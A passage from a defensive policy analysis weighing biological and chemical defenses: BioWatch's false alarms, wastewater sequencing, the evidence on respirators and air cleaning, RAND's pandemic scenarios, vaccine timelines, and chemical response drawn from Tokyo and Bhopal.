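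BioWatch tests the air for five agents. A collector draws air through a filter for up to 24 hours, a worker takes up to four hours to bring the filter to a laboratory, and testing takes up to eight more. Detection therefore takes 12 to 36 hours after a collector captures an agent. If a first PCR test is positive, the laboratory runs several more for other parts of the same organism's genome, and it declares an alarm only if these are positive too.

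From 2003 through 2014 the network produced 149 alarms, and none came from an attack or a threat to public health. HSToday reports that CDC scientists called all of them false positives. GAO notes that organisms living naturally in many parts of the country have set off alarms, and in those cases the tests found real genetic material.

GAO was more concerned that nobody knew how well BioWatch could detect an attack. DHS officials said it could detect attacks large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but they had never defined how well the equipment had to perform to do that. Nobody can release the real agents in a city as a test, so the evidence came from test chambers, harmless substitutes and computer models, and DHS had not combined these into an overall estimate. GAO also recounts that in 2011 the National Academies questioned the system's ability to detect attacks and found that the rush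 to deploy it had left too little time for testing. BioWatch has detected no attacks, but this is weak evidence of how well it would work, since there may have been none to detect.

Attempts to replace BioWatch have stalled. In 2014, DHS canceled an automated version meant to give results in under six hours. It later put another replacement on hold, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold*. BioWatch still runs in more than 30 metropolitan areas with 24-hour filters and PCR, according to DHS's April 2026 funding notice, *BioWatch Limited Competition 2026*.

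BioWatch's place in government is less settled. Congress broke up its parent office in the 2026 budget and moved $84 million for a "Biological Support Program" to the federal emergency agency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis*. The amount suggests that most of this money is for BioWatch. AFCEA, a defense technology association, reports that the White House's 2027 proposal would keep funding BioWatch but restore the parent office inside the federal cybersecurity agency.

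BioWatch has had some benefits that don't depend on its sensors. An opinion article in The Hill says Seattle's BioWatch committees were the only place where health and public safety leaders met regularly, and credits this group with the first detection of COVID-19 in the United States. That is a good reason to fund the committees, but it doesn't show that the air filters work.

Designers of sequencing networks can avoid repeating BioWatch's rushed start by testing their systems in stages. Patel and colleagues propose four: adding simulated outbreaks to real data, adding harmless viruses to samples, putting harmless viruses into airplane toilets before samples are collected, and checking whether the system spots new variants of common viruses in time. The last stage is especially valuable because it tests the whole system on real outbreaks, a test BioWatch has never been able to run.

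### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when the event it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose 30 cities each run one test a day for ten years, about 110,000 tests in total, and one release happens in that time. The test detects 99% of releases and gives a false alarm 0.1% of the time when there is no release. The cities can expect about 110 false alarms and one real alarm, so the chance that any given alarm is real is about 0.9%.

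In general, if a share b of tests take place during a real release, the test catches a share s of those, and it gives a false alarm in a share f of the others, the chance that an alarm is real is

sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

When b is tiny, the result depends mostly on how f compares with b. Improving s from 99% to 100% changes almost nothing.

BioWatch did much better than the test in this example. If all 600 collectors had run every day for 12 years, they would have produced about 2.6 million samples, or about 18,000 for each alarm. Officials still had to deal with an alarm about once a month.

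A second test helps a great deal if its errors have different causes. With a second test of the same accuracy, the false alarms in the example fall from 110 to about 0.1 in ten years, and an alarm that passes both tests has about a 90% chance of being real. But if one false alarm in ten comes from something that triggers both tests, such as a contaminated sample or a harmless relative of the pathogen, 11 false alarms remain and the chance falls to about 8%. Repeating the test on the same filter doesn't remove this kind of error, called a common-mode failure. A fresh sample from another place, or a patient with matching symptoms, is much better confirmation.

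Contagion gives defenders one more way to tell real alarms from false ones, because a real outbreak grows and turns up in new places, while a contaminant usually doesn't. Officials can therefore wait for more evidence, but infections keep doubling while they wait. In RAND's system, requiring 1,000 sightings instead of 100 would delay the alarm by about five days.

### Whether checking is easier than hiding

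Supporters of the four-pillar plan expect detection to favor the defender in the long run, because checking something is generally easier than creating it. They argue that if an AI system can redesign a pathogen to escape notice, an equally capable system should be able to recognize the redesigned pathogen.

Experience with synthetic DNA orders counts against the broad version of this claim. Suppliers screen orders by comparing them with databases of known dangerous sequences. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how researchers showed in late 2025 that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that most commercial screening programs missed them. The redesigns were meant to preserve the proteins' function. The commission concludes that screening against such databases is increasingly insufficient.

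There is no quick test of whether an unfamiliar sequence will harm people, so screening programs look for resemblance to known threats. Attackers can also design around existing screening rules. Better AI may improve the defender's predictions, but somebody has to keep updating the screening.

The claim is more convincing for an outbreak already under way. Software doesn't have to predict what a sequence does if it can detect that the sequence is new and becoming more common in several cities at once. A pathogen has to spread to cause a catastrophe, so hiding it from this kind of monitoring is much harder than getting it past a database, provided that someone takes enough samples.

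SecureBio's software flags a small fraction of reads for people to review. As the data grew, reviewers risked getting more flagged reads than they could handle. AI models now settle the clear-cut cases, which has cut the human workload by about 80%. The remaining cases need expert judgment and are the most likely to include something new.

### Whether an alarm leads to action

An early alarm helps only if officials know what to do with it. In 2025, a contractor sequencing US wastewater found fragments of the COVID-19 virus together with material that looked synthetic, and could not rule out something malicious. Its report reached public health leaders just before a holiday weekend. The report was full of jargon and didn't explain how the contractor had collected the samples. Experts needed several days to establish that the material was laboratory contamination. *Why Metagenomic Surveillance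 Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026), a paper from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, describes the case and says that officials have no standard way to decide whether such a finding should worry them or how to respond.

An investigation lasting several days would take up much of the nine days that the RAND system leaves in the silent scenario. Familiar pathogens can also take a long time to investigate. In 2024, several sites found H5 bird flu in wastewater, and health departments spent considerable resources looking for human infections. The virus had come from milk processing plants and from washing farm vehicles.

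Money spent on faster detection would sometimes save more lives if it were spent elsewhere. GAO cites a model of an anthrax attack in which more people died when detection took two days and distributing medicine took ten than when detection took five days and distribution took two. Detection speed also matters less for diseases that develop slowly. In another model, a detector that took 4 hours and one that took 36 led to similar outcomes when symptoms took more than a week to appear.

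The Center for Health Security recommends that officials sort signals by level of concern and agree in advance who decides and what response each level triggers. This would let them respond to a weak signal with modest steps, such as retesting and taking more samples, and reserve shutdowns for confirmed threats. Once scientists have a suspicious sequence, they can design a PCR test for it, which laboratories can roll out much faster than more sequencing. SecureBio is looking for ways to shorten that step.

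US health departments have built detection and response together before, when they adopted genome sequencing for food poisoning through the PulseNet network. They introduced sequencing in phases, with shared methods and trained staff in the states. The Center for Health Security cites an estimate that this prevented 270,000 illnesses and saved $500 million a year. But PulseNet tracks known germs in people who are already ill. In the silent scenario, officials would have to close workplaces and hand out respirators because of a sequence found in sewage, before anyone felt ill.

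## Whether barriers and medicines can stop an unforeseen pathogen

Until scientists develop a vaccine or drug for a new pathogen, people have to rely on respirators and clean air. Both work well in the laboratory, but the evidence that they work in everyday use is much weaker.

### Why two respirators multiply

A mask's protection factor is the concentration of particles outside it divided by the concentration inside. With a factor of 100, the wearer inhales one particle for every hundred in the same volume of surrounding air. *Elastomeric Respirators for COVID 19 and the Next* explains that cloth and surgical masks offer limited protection because air passes around their edges. Respirators, by contrast, fit tightly against the face. Reusable ones have replaceable filters, but the National Academies note that wearers need a fit test.

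Suppose an infected person and a healthy person share a room, and each wears a respirator with a factor of 100 in both directions. The infected person's respirator lets out one in 100 of the particles they exhale, and the healthy person's lets in one in 100 of those that reach it. The healthy person therefore inhales 1/100 × 1/100, or one ten-thousandth, of the dose they would have inhaled if neither had worn one.

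The chance of infection may fall by less than the dose. If the healthy person would otherwise have inhaled 100 times the amount that typically causes infection, infection would have been almost certain. Wearing both respirators cuts the dose ten-thousandfold but lowers the chance of infection only about a hundredfold, to about 1%. The multiplication also requires both respirators to filter exhaled air. Many models have a valve that lets breath out unfiltered, so they mainly protect the wearer.

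Patel and colleagues at RAND cite a US government study in which some reusable half-masks had an average protection factor of 200 while people simulated work. They assume that a model without a valve would achieve the same factor for outgoing air, so one of the two factors they multiply is an assumption. US regulators assign these masks a factor of only 10, roughly what the worst-protected 5% of wearers get.

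One poorly fitting mask can account for most of what a group inhales. If nine workers have a protection factor of 1,000 and a tenth has a factor of 10, the average is 901. But together they inhale as much as if each had a factor of about 92, because nearly all the leakage is in the tenth worker's mask. Finding that worker with a fit test would help far more than buying better filters for the other nine.

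### How gaps in use change the result

People take respirators off to eat, drink and sleep. As an illustration, suppose that both people are unprotected in a share f of contacts and have ten-thousandfold protection in the rest. If R₀ is the reproduction number without protection, then

R ≈ R₀ × [f + (1 − f)/10,000]

With an R₀ of 10, the outbreak shrinks only if f is below about 10%. A half-hour lunch with colleagues takes up about 6% of an eight-hour shift, so two would exceed the limit. The table shows the largest gap at which an outbreak could still shrink for different levels of combined protection.

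| R₀ | Tenfold protection | Hundredfold protection | Ten-thousandfold protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25.9% | 32.7% | 33.3% |
| 10 | None | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| 18 | None | 4.6% | 5.5% |

Better equipment adds little once combined protection reaches a hundredfold. A respirator that people can tolerate for a whole shift is more valuable than one that filters better but that they take off more often.

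The formula holds when people take their respirators off at the same time, as they do at a shared meal. It also holds when people mix at random and a fixed tenth of them never wear a respirator, because the disease can keep spreading among that tenth. It overstates how much respirator use is needed if people take them off at separate, random times, since the other person's respirator still gives some protection. With an R₀ of 10, wearing a respirator in about 69% of contacts would then be enough, instead of 90%. Shared meals and family life often leave people unprotected at the same time, so 90% is probably closer to the truth.

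Actual mask-wearing has been well below either figure. In a large trial in Bangladesh during the COVID-19 pandemic, the economist Jason Abaluck and colleagues gave villagers free masks and encouraged their use, and proper mask-wearing rose from 13% to 42%. If those villagers had worn respirators with a factor of 100 at the same rate, an R₀ of 10 would have fallen only to between 3.4 and 5.8, depending on how much the gaps in people's mask-wearing overlapped. In a Danish trial in 2020, 46% of the people asked to wear masks outside the home reported doing so as instructed.

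A deadlier disease would probably make people more careful than the participants in these trials were, but the results still suggest that 90% would be very hard to reach. Staying at home lowers the requirement. If it prevents two-thirds of the infections that would otherwise occur, an R₀ of 10 falls to about 3.3 before anyone puts on a respirator, and the permissible gap rises to about 30%.

### Cleaning the air people share

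Clean air protects people during those gaps. Engineers measure it in equivalent air changes per hour. A device provides one if it reduces airborne pathogens as much as supplying one roomful of clean air an hour would. If no new pathogens enter, one equivalent air change per hour removes about 63% of them in an hour, and three remove about 95%.

If an infected person keeps breathing out infectious particles, their concentration settles at a level inversely proportional to the total removal rate. Tripling that rate cuts the dose to a third, and in the illustration it would raise the permissible gap from 10% to about 30%. Faster removal works for air that has mixed across a room, but much less well for two people talking face to face.

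*Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics* (Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues, 2025) compares the main ways to clean indoor air. Portable air cleaners draw air through a filter. Upper-room ultraviolet lamps shine above people's heads and damage pathogens' genetic material. Air currents then carry the treated air down. Far-ultraviolet light, or far-UVC, has a shorter wavelength that barely penetrates skin, so lamps can treat the air people are breathing. Triethylene glycol, a vapor also used in stage fog, kills microbes by drying them out. The respirator figures in the table come from Patel and colleagues, and the other costs and air-change rates come from Lerner and colleagues.

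| Measure | Measured effect | Cost | Best evidence on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable respirator | Average factor of 200 for some models | $25–$50 | Simulated work |
| Portable air cleaner | 10 air changes an hour in a small room | Under $100 if homemade | Randomized trial, no benefit found |
| Upper-room ultraviolet | 24 air changes an hour against tuberculosis in hospital rooms | $900–$1,600 per fixture | Randomized trial, no clear benefit |
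| Far-UVC | 35–184 air changes an hour in a test chamber | $10,000–$20,000 a year per 1,000 square feet | Small trial without randomization |
| Triethylene glycol vapor | About 9–17 air changes an hour in ventilated tests | Under $300 for a dispenser covering 600 square feet, plus fluid | Old hospital and barracks trials, unclear results |

Unlike filters, light and vapor have to kill the pathogen, so their effect depends on its biology. According to *Determinants of Microbial Resistance to Far-UVC 222 nm in Healthcare Pathogens*, low doses of far-UVC inactivate respiratory viruses with a fatty outer envelope, but bacterial spores require much higher doses. Far-UVC therefore protects against a somewhat narrower range of pathogens than a filter does, although it can clean air much faster.

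Filters may clean the air too slowly to stop a very contagious disease. Lerner and colleagues cite a model of measles in schools with high-grade ventilation filters, more outdoor air and powerful portable air cleaners. In the model, unvaccinated students in these schools still had 30 times the risk of vaccinated students in schools without these measures.

The safety evidence on far-UVC is limited. The only long-term human study that Lerner and colleagues found followed six eye doctors for a year, who were exposed for an average of about seven hours a week. *Far-ultraviolet light causes direct DNA damage in human lung cells and tissues* reports signs of DNA damage that increased with the dose when lung cells and windpipe tissue were directly exposed to the light. That is a serious concern for treatments inside the airways, but light from ceiling lamps doesn't reach the lungs. The lamps also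 produce ozone, so rooms need ventilation or carbon filters.

These doubts matter more for a school that would run the lamps for decades than for an emergency lasting months. Lerner and colleagues recommend upper-room lamps and portable air cleaners in places where people stay for long periods, and would already allow far-UVC and glycol vapor where most visits are short.

### What happened in care homes

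The best recent trials, in care homes for older people, had disappointing results. In *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues tested ultraviolet lamps in the common areas of Australian homes. Each zone had 3.81 respiratory infections per six-week cycle with the lamps on and 4.17 with them off, according to ASCP's *Germicidal UV Lights In Common Areas Of Long Term Elder Care Facilities* (2025). This reduction of about 9% was too small for the trial to distinguish from chance. A later analysis of the whole study period found 0.32 fewer infections a week, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

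CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes* describes a British randomized trial of portable air filters that covered more than 1,100 residents in 48 homes with filters and 47 without. The researchers found no evidence that the filters reduced winter respiratory infections, antibiotic use or staff absences. CIDRAP's headline points to improper use as part of the problem. University of Bristol's *Portable air filters don't cut infection rates in care homes* reports that the researchers advise homes to continue with standard measures, including vaccines.

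The far-UVC results look much better but are less reliable. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) followed 12 Danish homes for six months. The home with lamps only in its common rooms had 88% fewer infections treated in hospital than the ten homes without lamps, after adjustment for age. The home that also had lamps in residents' rooms had only 31% fewer, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

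If the light caused the fall in infections, more light should have produced a larger fall. Each lamp group had only one home, and the homes were not randomly assigned, so some other difference between them could explain the results. For example, staff cleaned the common rooms daily at the more successful home and weekly at the other. The infection count also included urinary infections, many of which come from bacteria that residents already carry. One of the researchers works for the lamps' manufacturer.

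Gaps in coverage could explain some of the failures. If residents catch most infections in their bedrooms or from the staff who wash and feed them, even perfectly clean air in the lounge can prevent only the rest. Lerner and colleagues mention a similar explanation for early trials of ultraviolet light in schools, where children may have infected one another on school buses. The care-home trials are therefore good evidence against expecting much from a few devices in shared rooms. They are weaker evidence about an emergency in which people combine clean air with respirators and isolation, because nobody has tested that combination in a trial.

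### RAND's fast scenario

In their "fast" scenario, Patel and colleagues combine respirators and clean air against a new airborne pathogen that kills everyone it infects. Infections double every 3.43 days, about as fast as COVID-19 spread in China's Hubei province just after the first strict lockdowns. The goal is to keep at least half of 16 million vital workers healthy until a vaccine arrives, 130 days after the first death. Without better barriers, a single infection spreads to half of these workers by day 79.

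Patel and colleagues model a room in which the pathogen builds up to a steady concentration. To keep the most exposed workers from inhaling more than one infectious dose during the outbreak, the defenses have to satisfy

Pᵢ × Pₒ × λ ≥ 100,000 per hour

Here Pᵢ is the respirators' inward protection factor, Pₒ is their outward factor, and λ is the number of equivalent air changes per hour. If both factors are 200, their product is 40,000, and 2.5 air changes per hour are enough. If the respirators had valves and gave no outward protection, the same rooms would need 500 air changes per hour, compared with the 69 that Lerner and colleagues give for an ultra-clean operating room.

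Even when the defenses meet this requirement, the most exposed workers remain at high risk. In the standard model, someone who inhales an average of one infectious dose has about a 63% chance of infection. Reducing that chance to 10% would take about 24 air changes per hour instead of 2.5. Most workers would face lower exposure, so the plan could still protect more than half of them.

Patel and colleagues recommend buying 16 million reusable respirators without valves, plus enough equipment to clean the air in every vital workplace. They base the cost of air cleaning on 10 million portable filters. Buying everything within a year would cost about $1.8 billion, and spreading the purchases over three to five years would halve that. They know of no evidence that the United States has enough of either. Respirator filters typically last two to five years in storage, so a stockpile would need replacement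 filters even if the masks lasted ten.

The plan assumes that the government responds fully as soon as the first person dies, that vital workers never remove their respirators indoors at work or miss a shift out of fear, and that everyone else has no contact outside their households. Patel and colleagues state these assumptions openly and add that imperfect behavior may call for further measures. Their result shows that the equipment could be good enough, but leaves open whether the plan would work given how people actually behave.

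One useful proposal is to test the full set of protections at some isolated military bases and compare their rates of ordinary respiratory infections with those at unprotected bases. If the measures failed against flu, they would also fail against a far more contagious pathogen, but success against flu would be much weaker evidence that they could stop such a pathogen.

The study isn't independent support for the four-pillar plan, because Coefficient Giving helped fund it and two researchers whose work underlies the plan gave feedback on it.

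### The race to make a medicine

Medicines can easily arrive in time when defenders have guessed the pathogen correctly. The US Strategic National Stockpile can start sending supplies within 12 hours of approving a request. The government doesn't publish a full inventory, but the stockpile holds antibiotics and vaccines against smallpox and anthrax. It is stocked mainly for past threats. In 2021, a congressional investigation found that nearly half its budget over the previous decade had gone to a single anthrax vaccine.

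COVID-19 is the best measured case of a new pathogen. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on January 11, 2020. The table shows how many days later the fastest mRNA vaccines reached each step.

| Step | Days after the genome's publication |
|---|---|
| Moderna settled on its vaccine's design | 2 |
| The first volunteer received a dose | 65 |
| Large trials began | 198 |
| Pfizer and BioNTech announced their first results | 303 |
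| The United Kingdom authorized their vaccine | 326 |
| Half the US population was fully vaccinated | 573 |

Designing the vaccine took two days, while testing, manufacture and delivery took more than a year and a half. Even if AI makes vaccine design instantaneous, it will save little time unless the later steps also speed up. Delivery was even slower in low-income countries, where fewer than one in ten people had received a dose by the end of 2021.

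The 100 Days Mission aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognizing a new threat. The G7 countries backed the idea in 2021, and the US National Biodefense Strategy adopted a version in 2022 that also calls for enough doses for everyone in the country 30 days later. The plan depends on doing much of the work in advance. Researchers would develop prototype vaccines for families of viruses, regulators would agree on trial designs, and factories would be ready to switch products.

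Preparation of this kind let health workers in Uganda begin testing a vaccine in February 2025, four days after officials declared an outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola. Doses of the experimental vaccine already existed. Nobody has yet tried the full 100-day sequence on a new pandemic. Patel and colleagues assume in their scenarios that it works, but they call it an ambitious goal and note that many pathogens have resisted vaccine development for decades.

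US support for the work has been mixed. In August 2025, the health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. But Congress rejected the proposed 2026 cut to BARDA and slightly increased the agency's budget.

A vaccine developed within 100 days might still come too late. In the fast scenario, unless barriers protect vital workers, half of them are infected about seven weeks before the vaccine arrives. If a vaccine took as long to develop as it did for COVID-19, these workers would have to rely on barriers for most of a year before the first authorization, and many of them for longer.

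Broad-spectrum drugs could help sooner because they already exist. Antibiotics work against many bacteria, but antivirals tend to be narrower. Remdesivir, which doctors had already tested on Ebola patients, received US emergency authorization for COVID-19 on May 1, 2020, 111 days after the virus's genome was published. It shortened illness in one major trial, but a larger World Health Organization trial found at most a small effect on deaths.

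Dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, did more for the sickest patients. It calms the body's inflammatory response instead of attacking the virus, and in a large British trial it cut deaths among people on ventilators by about a third. Drugs like this may work against several diseases, even if nobody predicted which one would come. But they reduce deaths only among people who are already ill and don't stop the disease from spreading.

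### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria, which nobody is known to have made, would challenge almost every defense in this section. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that these bacteria could escape many of the immune defenses of people, animals and plants, and might have few natural predators. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that the danger is much smaller than they fear.

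In RAND's "saturating" scenario, a pathogen of this kind multiplies outdoors until it is as common in the air as ordinary bacteria are now. Patel and colleagues assume that this takes a year, that inhaling a single organism is enough to infect someone, and that no medicine is available during that year. They describe the final concentration as an extreme upper bound. They assume that outdoor air contains an average of 10,000 organisms per cubic meter during the first year. A person who breathes one cubic meter an hour would need an average protection factor of about 100 million to inhale no more than one organism that year.

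Respirators lose their multiplying effect here because the pathogen comes from the environment, not from an infected person whose breath could also be filtered. A worker outdoors wearing a respirator with a protection factor of 200 would inhale about 50 organisms an hour.

For shelter, Patel and colleagues sketch a sealed building inspired by the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens, but designed to keep pathogens out rather than in. Fans push air through two successive high-grade filters and keep the pressure inside higher than outside, so that air leaks only outward. People wear respirators while working in the main space and take them off in filtered tents inside it. Airlocks and disinfection let workers come and go. For ordinary homes, Patel and colleagues suggest kits with sealing materials, a ventilation unit that fits a doorway, and a tent for one room.

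The main space has a calculated protection factor of 200 million, assuming that no unfiltered air leaks in. If it leaked in at 0.1% of the building's volume per hour, the factor would fall to about 2,000. Wind, opening doors and temperature differences could all cause leaks, and nobody has shown that a large building can prevent them for a year. Patel and colleagues also cite experiments from the 1970s in which adding filters in series brought diminishing returns, which would make the calculated factor too high even in a perfectly sealed building.

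Protection outdoors is harder still. Patel and colleagues say a worker who spends four hours a day outside needs a protection factor of more than 43.8 million, although their own formula gives 14.6 million. No respirator that filters outside air comes close to either figure. Patel and colleagues suggest gastight suits with a self-contained air supply, which in theory let nothing in, but they have no estimate of how well the suits work in practice. Workers would also have to put them on and take them off hundreds of times without carrying the pathogen inside.

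The scenario leaves food and water largely unexamined. Cooking and filtering should kill or remove the bacteria, but Patel and colleagues aren't confident that this would be enough, and they don't model the loss of crops. Finland and Switzerland already have bomb shelters for most of their people, many with filters against biological and chemical attack, but the two countries have only about 0.2% of the world's population.

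Patel and colleagues therefore recommend research before any mass purchase. They propose a one-month review of classified data on military shelters, followed by a six-month program, costing tens of millions of dollars, to study leaks and ways to seal existing buildings. Engineers would then build and test prototypes. The first working shelters would go to national leaders and the workers who support them. Everyone else would depend on plans to convert homes and warehouses after the threat appears.

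## Whether chemical attacks can be contained

Chemicals dilute instead of multiplying, so missing one release is far less dangerous than missing the start of a pandemic, but defenders have much less time to respond. According to Arizona Emergency Information Network's *Chemical Emergencies*, chemical agents are difficult to deliver in lethal concentrations, but some take effect within seconds or minutes. Medicine stored in another city would arrive too late for the worst cases, so defenders need equipment and trained people close to every place where a release could happen.

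### Tokyo, 1995

On March 20, 1995, members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on three Tokyo subway lines during the morning rush hour. Nerve agents disrupt the signals that control muscles and glands, and severe poisoning can stop breathing. The attack killed 14 people and injured more than 6,000, according to Jiji Press' *Ex-ER Doctor Recalls Fear Treating Victims in 1995 Sarin Attack*. A larger release could have killed many more, but killing a million people would take about 70,000 attacks with Tokyo's death toll.

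The subway's control center learned of a serious problem that morning but let trains keep running, and contamination reached 15 stations, according to *Recognize the Importance of Partner Communications*, a training page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The police took about 40 minutes to order rescuers entering the subway to wear gas masks.

Staff at St. Luke's International Hospital, a short walk from one of the affected stations, first heard that there had been an explosion. The hospital treated about 640 victims that day. FEMA reports that staff at one nearby hospital learned from television that the poison was sarin, about two and a half hours after their first patient arrived, and only then began giving the right antidote. Of 210 hospitals and clinics, 145 first learned the poison's name from the television announcement.

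A doctor who had treated victims of the cult's earlier sarin attack in Matsumoto recognized the symptoms on television and phoned hospitals to warn them. Those few calls probably did more good than a large delivery of drugs would have done later in the day. Teaching doctors to recognize the symptoms costs little, even across a whole country.

### Bhopal, 1984

A release from an industrial store can kill far more people. On the night of December 2, 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a chemical used to make pesticides, began leaking from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. The gas drifted into crowded neighborhoods nearby while people slept. The state government later paid compensation for 3,787 deaths and more than 570,000 injuries, and some estimates that include later deaths exceed 15,000. Even by the lower count, the leak killed about 270 times as many people as the Tokyo attack.

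The plant had several safety systems to contain a leak, but they were out of service or too small. Residents didn't know how to protect themselves, and doctors didn't know at first what they were treating. Union Carbide blamed sabotage by a worker, while critics blamed poor maintenance and cost-cutting. If the critics are right, the loss of several safety systems was a common-mode failure. Under either explanation, a leak from a much smaller stock of the chemical could not have harmed so many people.

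Toxicity matters as well as quantity. *Modelling Mass Casualty Decontamination Systems Informed by Field Exercise Data* describes a 1976 leak from a chemical plant near Seveso, Italy. People in the path of the cloud had headaches and irritated eyes, and a few children went to the hospital with skin lesions.

### Antidotes that have to arrive within minutes

The United States stores nerve agent antidotes around the country through a program called CHEMPACK. ASPR, the federal agency that runs the national stockpile, explains in *CHEMPACK Program* that patients need these antidotes within minutes, so the stockpile's usual 12-hour delivery would be too slow. According to HHS's *CHEMPACK*, hospitals keep very limited supplies of their own, and the drugs are costly and eventually expire.

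ASPR keeps 1,974 containers of nerve agent antidotes at about 1,330 locations, mostly hospitals and fire stations, according to its *CHEMPACK*. Local officials can open them without asking the federal government. Each container can treat up to 454 or 1,000 people, depending on its type. The drugs work even if nobody knows which nerve agent was used, but they cover only that family of poisons and would not have helped in Bhopal.

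Together the containers could treat between 0.9 million and 2 million people. But because they are spread out to cover every place, as in the ten-target budget example, an average location has only one or two. Most of the rest would be too far away to help in any one attack.

More than 90% of the population is within an hour of a container, but an hour is too long for the most severely poisoned. *Impact of antidote quantity, timing and prehospital strategies* (De Rouck, Benhassine and colleagues, 2025) simulated the medical response to a nerve agent attack on the Brussels subway. Of the 25 simulated victims whom prompt treatment could save, between 8 and 24 died before reaching a hospital, depending on how soon a specialist medical team arrived, how many antidote doses were available and whether patients went straight to a hospital.

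In the simulation, deaths rose steeply when the specialist team took more than about 11 minutes to arrive. More antidote helped, but the benefit shrank beyond 40 to 60 doses and when the drugs came late. The simulated responders perform every task perfectly, so real delays would probably cause more deaths. In Belgium the antidotes travel with the team, so the simulation can't separate the benefit of the drugs from that of the team's other care.

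Placing containers within ten minutes of everyone, instead of an hour, could take about 36 times as many locations, or about 48,000, because the area a vehicle can reach grows with the square of the driving time. The true number would be lower, since many people in cities already live much less than an hour from a container. De Rouck and colleagues suggest the cheaper remedy of giving antidotes to the ambulance and hazardous-materials crews who go to the scene anyway.

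CHEMPACK was not expanding as of 2024. A site could add a container only if another site returned one, according to *CHEMPACK Essentials Training* (2024), a presentation from NPAIHB, a tribal health organization in the Pacific Northwest.

ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) estimates that the country needs $1.13 billion for all chemical countermeasures from 2025 through 2029, including the program's upkeep. That is less than 2% of the $66.9 billion it estimates for all threats, and Congress has not granted the full amount. One contract for autoinjectors, the ready-filled syringes that responders use, is worth up to $129 million, according to Drug Development & Delivery's *Kindeva Awarded Up to $129 Million to Supply DuoDote Autoinjectors*.

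### Detectors and the decision to stop the trains

Detectors in stations could raise the alarm before many people fall ill. Washington's subway began using chemical detectors in the early 2000s, together with cameras that let operators check whether passengers are in trouble.

False alarms are a problem here too. Suppose 100 detectors each take a reading every minute, and one clean reading in a million sets off an alarm. The network would then give about one false alarm a week. Health officials with a suspicious wastewater sample can take another, but subway controllers have only a minute or two to decide whether to stop the trains. A camera is a good second test because it shows whether passengers are collapsing, which the usual causes of false alarms don't make them do.

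Every site needs its own detectors and the money to maintain them, so they make sense only in a limited number of crowded, enclosed places. They also help only if controllers act on the alarms. During the Tokyo subway attack, the control center already knew about a serious problem and kept the trains running, so clear authority to stop them might have helped more than a faster sensor.

In *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, a RAND paper based on five expert workshops, Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) expect that AI can improve detection and crisis response. They also warn that it could enable "more-sophisticated or destabilizing" capabilities for states and other groups. The paper is a research agenda and doesn't settle which effect will be larger, and its summary doesn't specifically predict that chemical agents will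 become harder to detect. If they did, detectors would become less effective, especially those that look for listed substances. Doctors could still recognize nerve agent poisoning from the symptoms and use the same antidotes.

### Masks, decontamination and ventilation

Protective equipment for responders is much easier to provide than equipment for every station, because its cost grows with the number of responders, who can take it to any site. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) concludes that the first responders in Tokyo quickly suspected a poison but lacked the training and equipment to avoid exposure. At St. Luke's, 110 staff, or 23%, developed symptoms. *Gaps in Prehospital Care for Patients Exposed to a Chemical Attack* describes another group of medical staff who waited six hours for confirmation that their patients had sarin poisoning. Six of the caregivers needed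 an antidote themselves.

Respirators stockpiled for a pandemic would not be enough in a chemical attack, because filters that stop particles don't stop gases. Responders need different cartridges and, for some agents, suits that protect the skin. Passengers are unlikely to have any of this equipment with them.

Decontaminating a large crowd is slow. De Rouck and colleagues assume that a person who can walk takes about 3.7 minutes to undress, wipe down with absorbent material and put on clean clothes. With 20 lanes, responders could process about 330 people an hour. If 5,000 people came, roughly as many as sought medical help in Tokyo, the work would take about 15 hours. But FEMA says many of the people who went to Tokyo's hospitals were at little or no risk, so clear public instructions could shorten the line more cheaply than adding lanes.

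Good ventilation can dilute an agent before anyone identifies it. *The Tokyo subway sarin attack* (1998), a report on St. Luke's response, recommends that architects plan emergency department ventilation with such attacks in mind. It also calls for decontamination areas, protective suits and masks at every hospital in Japan.

Removing gases from a building's air takes carbon or similar filters, which don't catch every chemical and eventually fill up. Fitting them in every public building would be hard to justify for chemical attacks alone, particularly as ordinary particle filters do more against disease. A plan for when to shut off a building's outside air is much cheaper. It could help against a cloud from a nearby plant, but could make things worse if the chemical were released indoors.

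### Guarding hazardous stocks or removing them

Help after a chemical release often comes too late, so there is a strong case for protecting large stores of dangerous chemicals or getting rid of them. From 2007 to 2023, the US government regulated security at sites with such stores through the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS). GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, reports that the program classed about 3,200 of roughly 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk. These sites had to meet 18 security standards and undergo inspections. More than 89 million people live or work within two miles of facilities that use high-risk chemicals.

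Concentrating on 7% of the sites made the coverage problem manageable, although attackers could still target the rest. The program ended for political reasons. The House of Representatives voted 409–1 to renew it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate just before the program's legal authority expired in July 2023, according to Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023).

Congress had not restored CFATS when GAO reported in September 2026. Companies now decide for themselves what security they need, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the program, can't compel them to fix weaknesses. CISA still offers voluntary help, but it has stopped most on-site assessments, and its staff available for chemical security fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later. Chemical Facility Security News (2026) reports that the president's budget proposal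 for 2026 would also have cut $40 million and 178 positions tied to the lapsed program.

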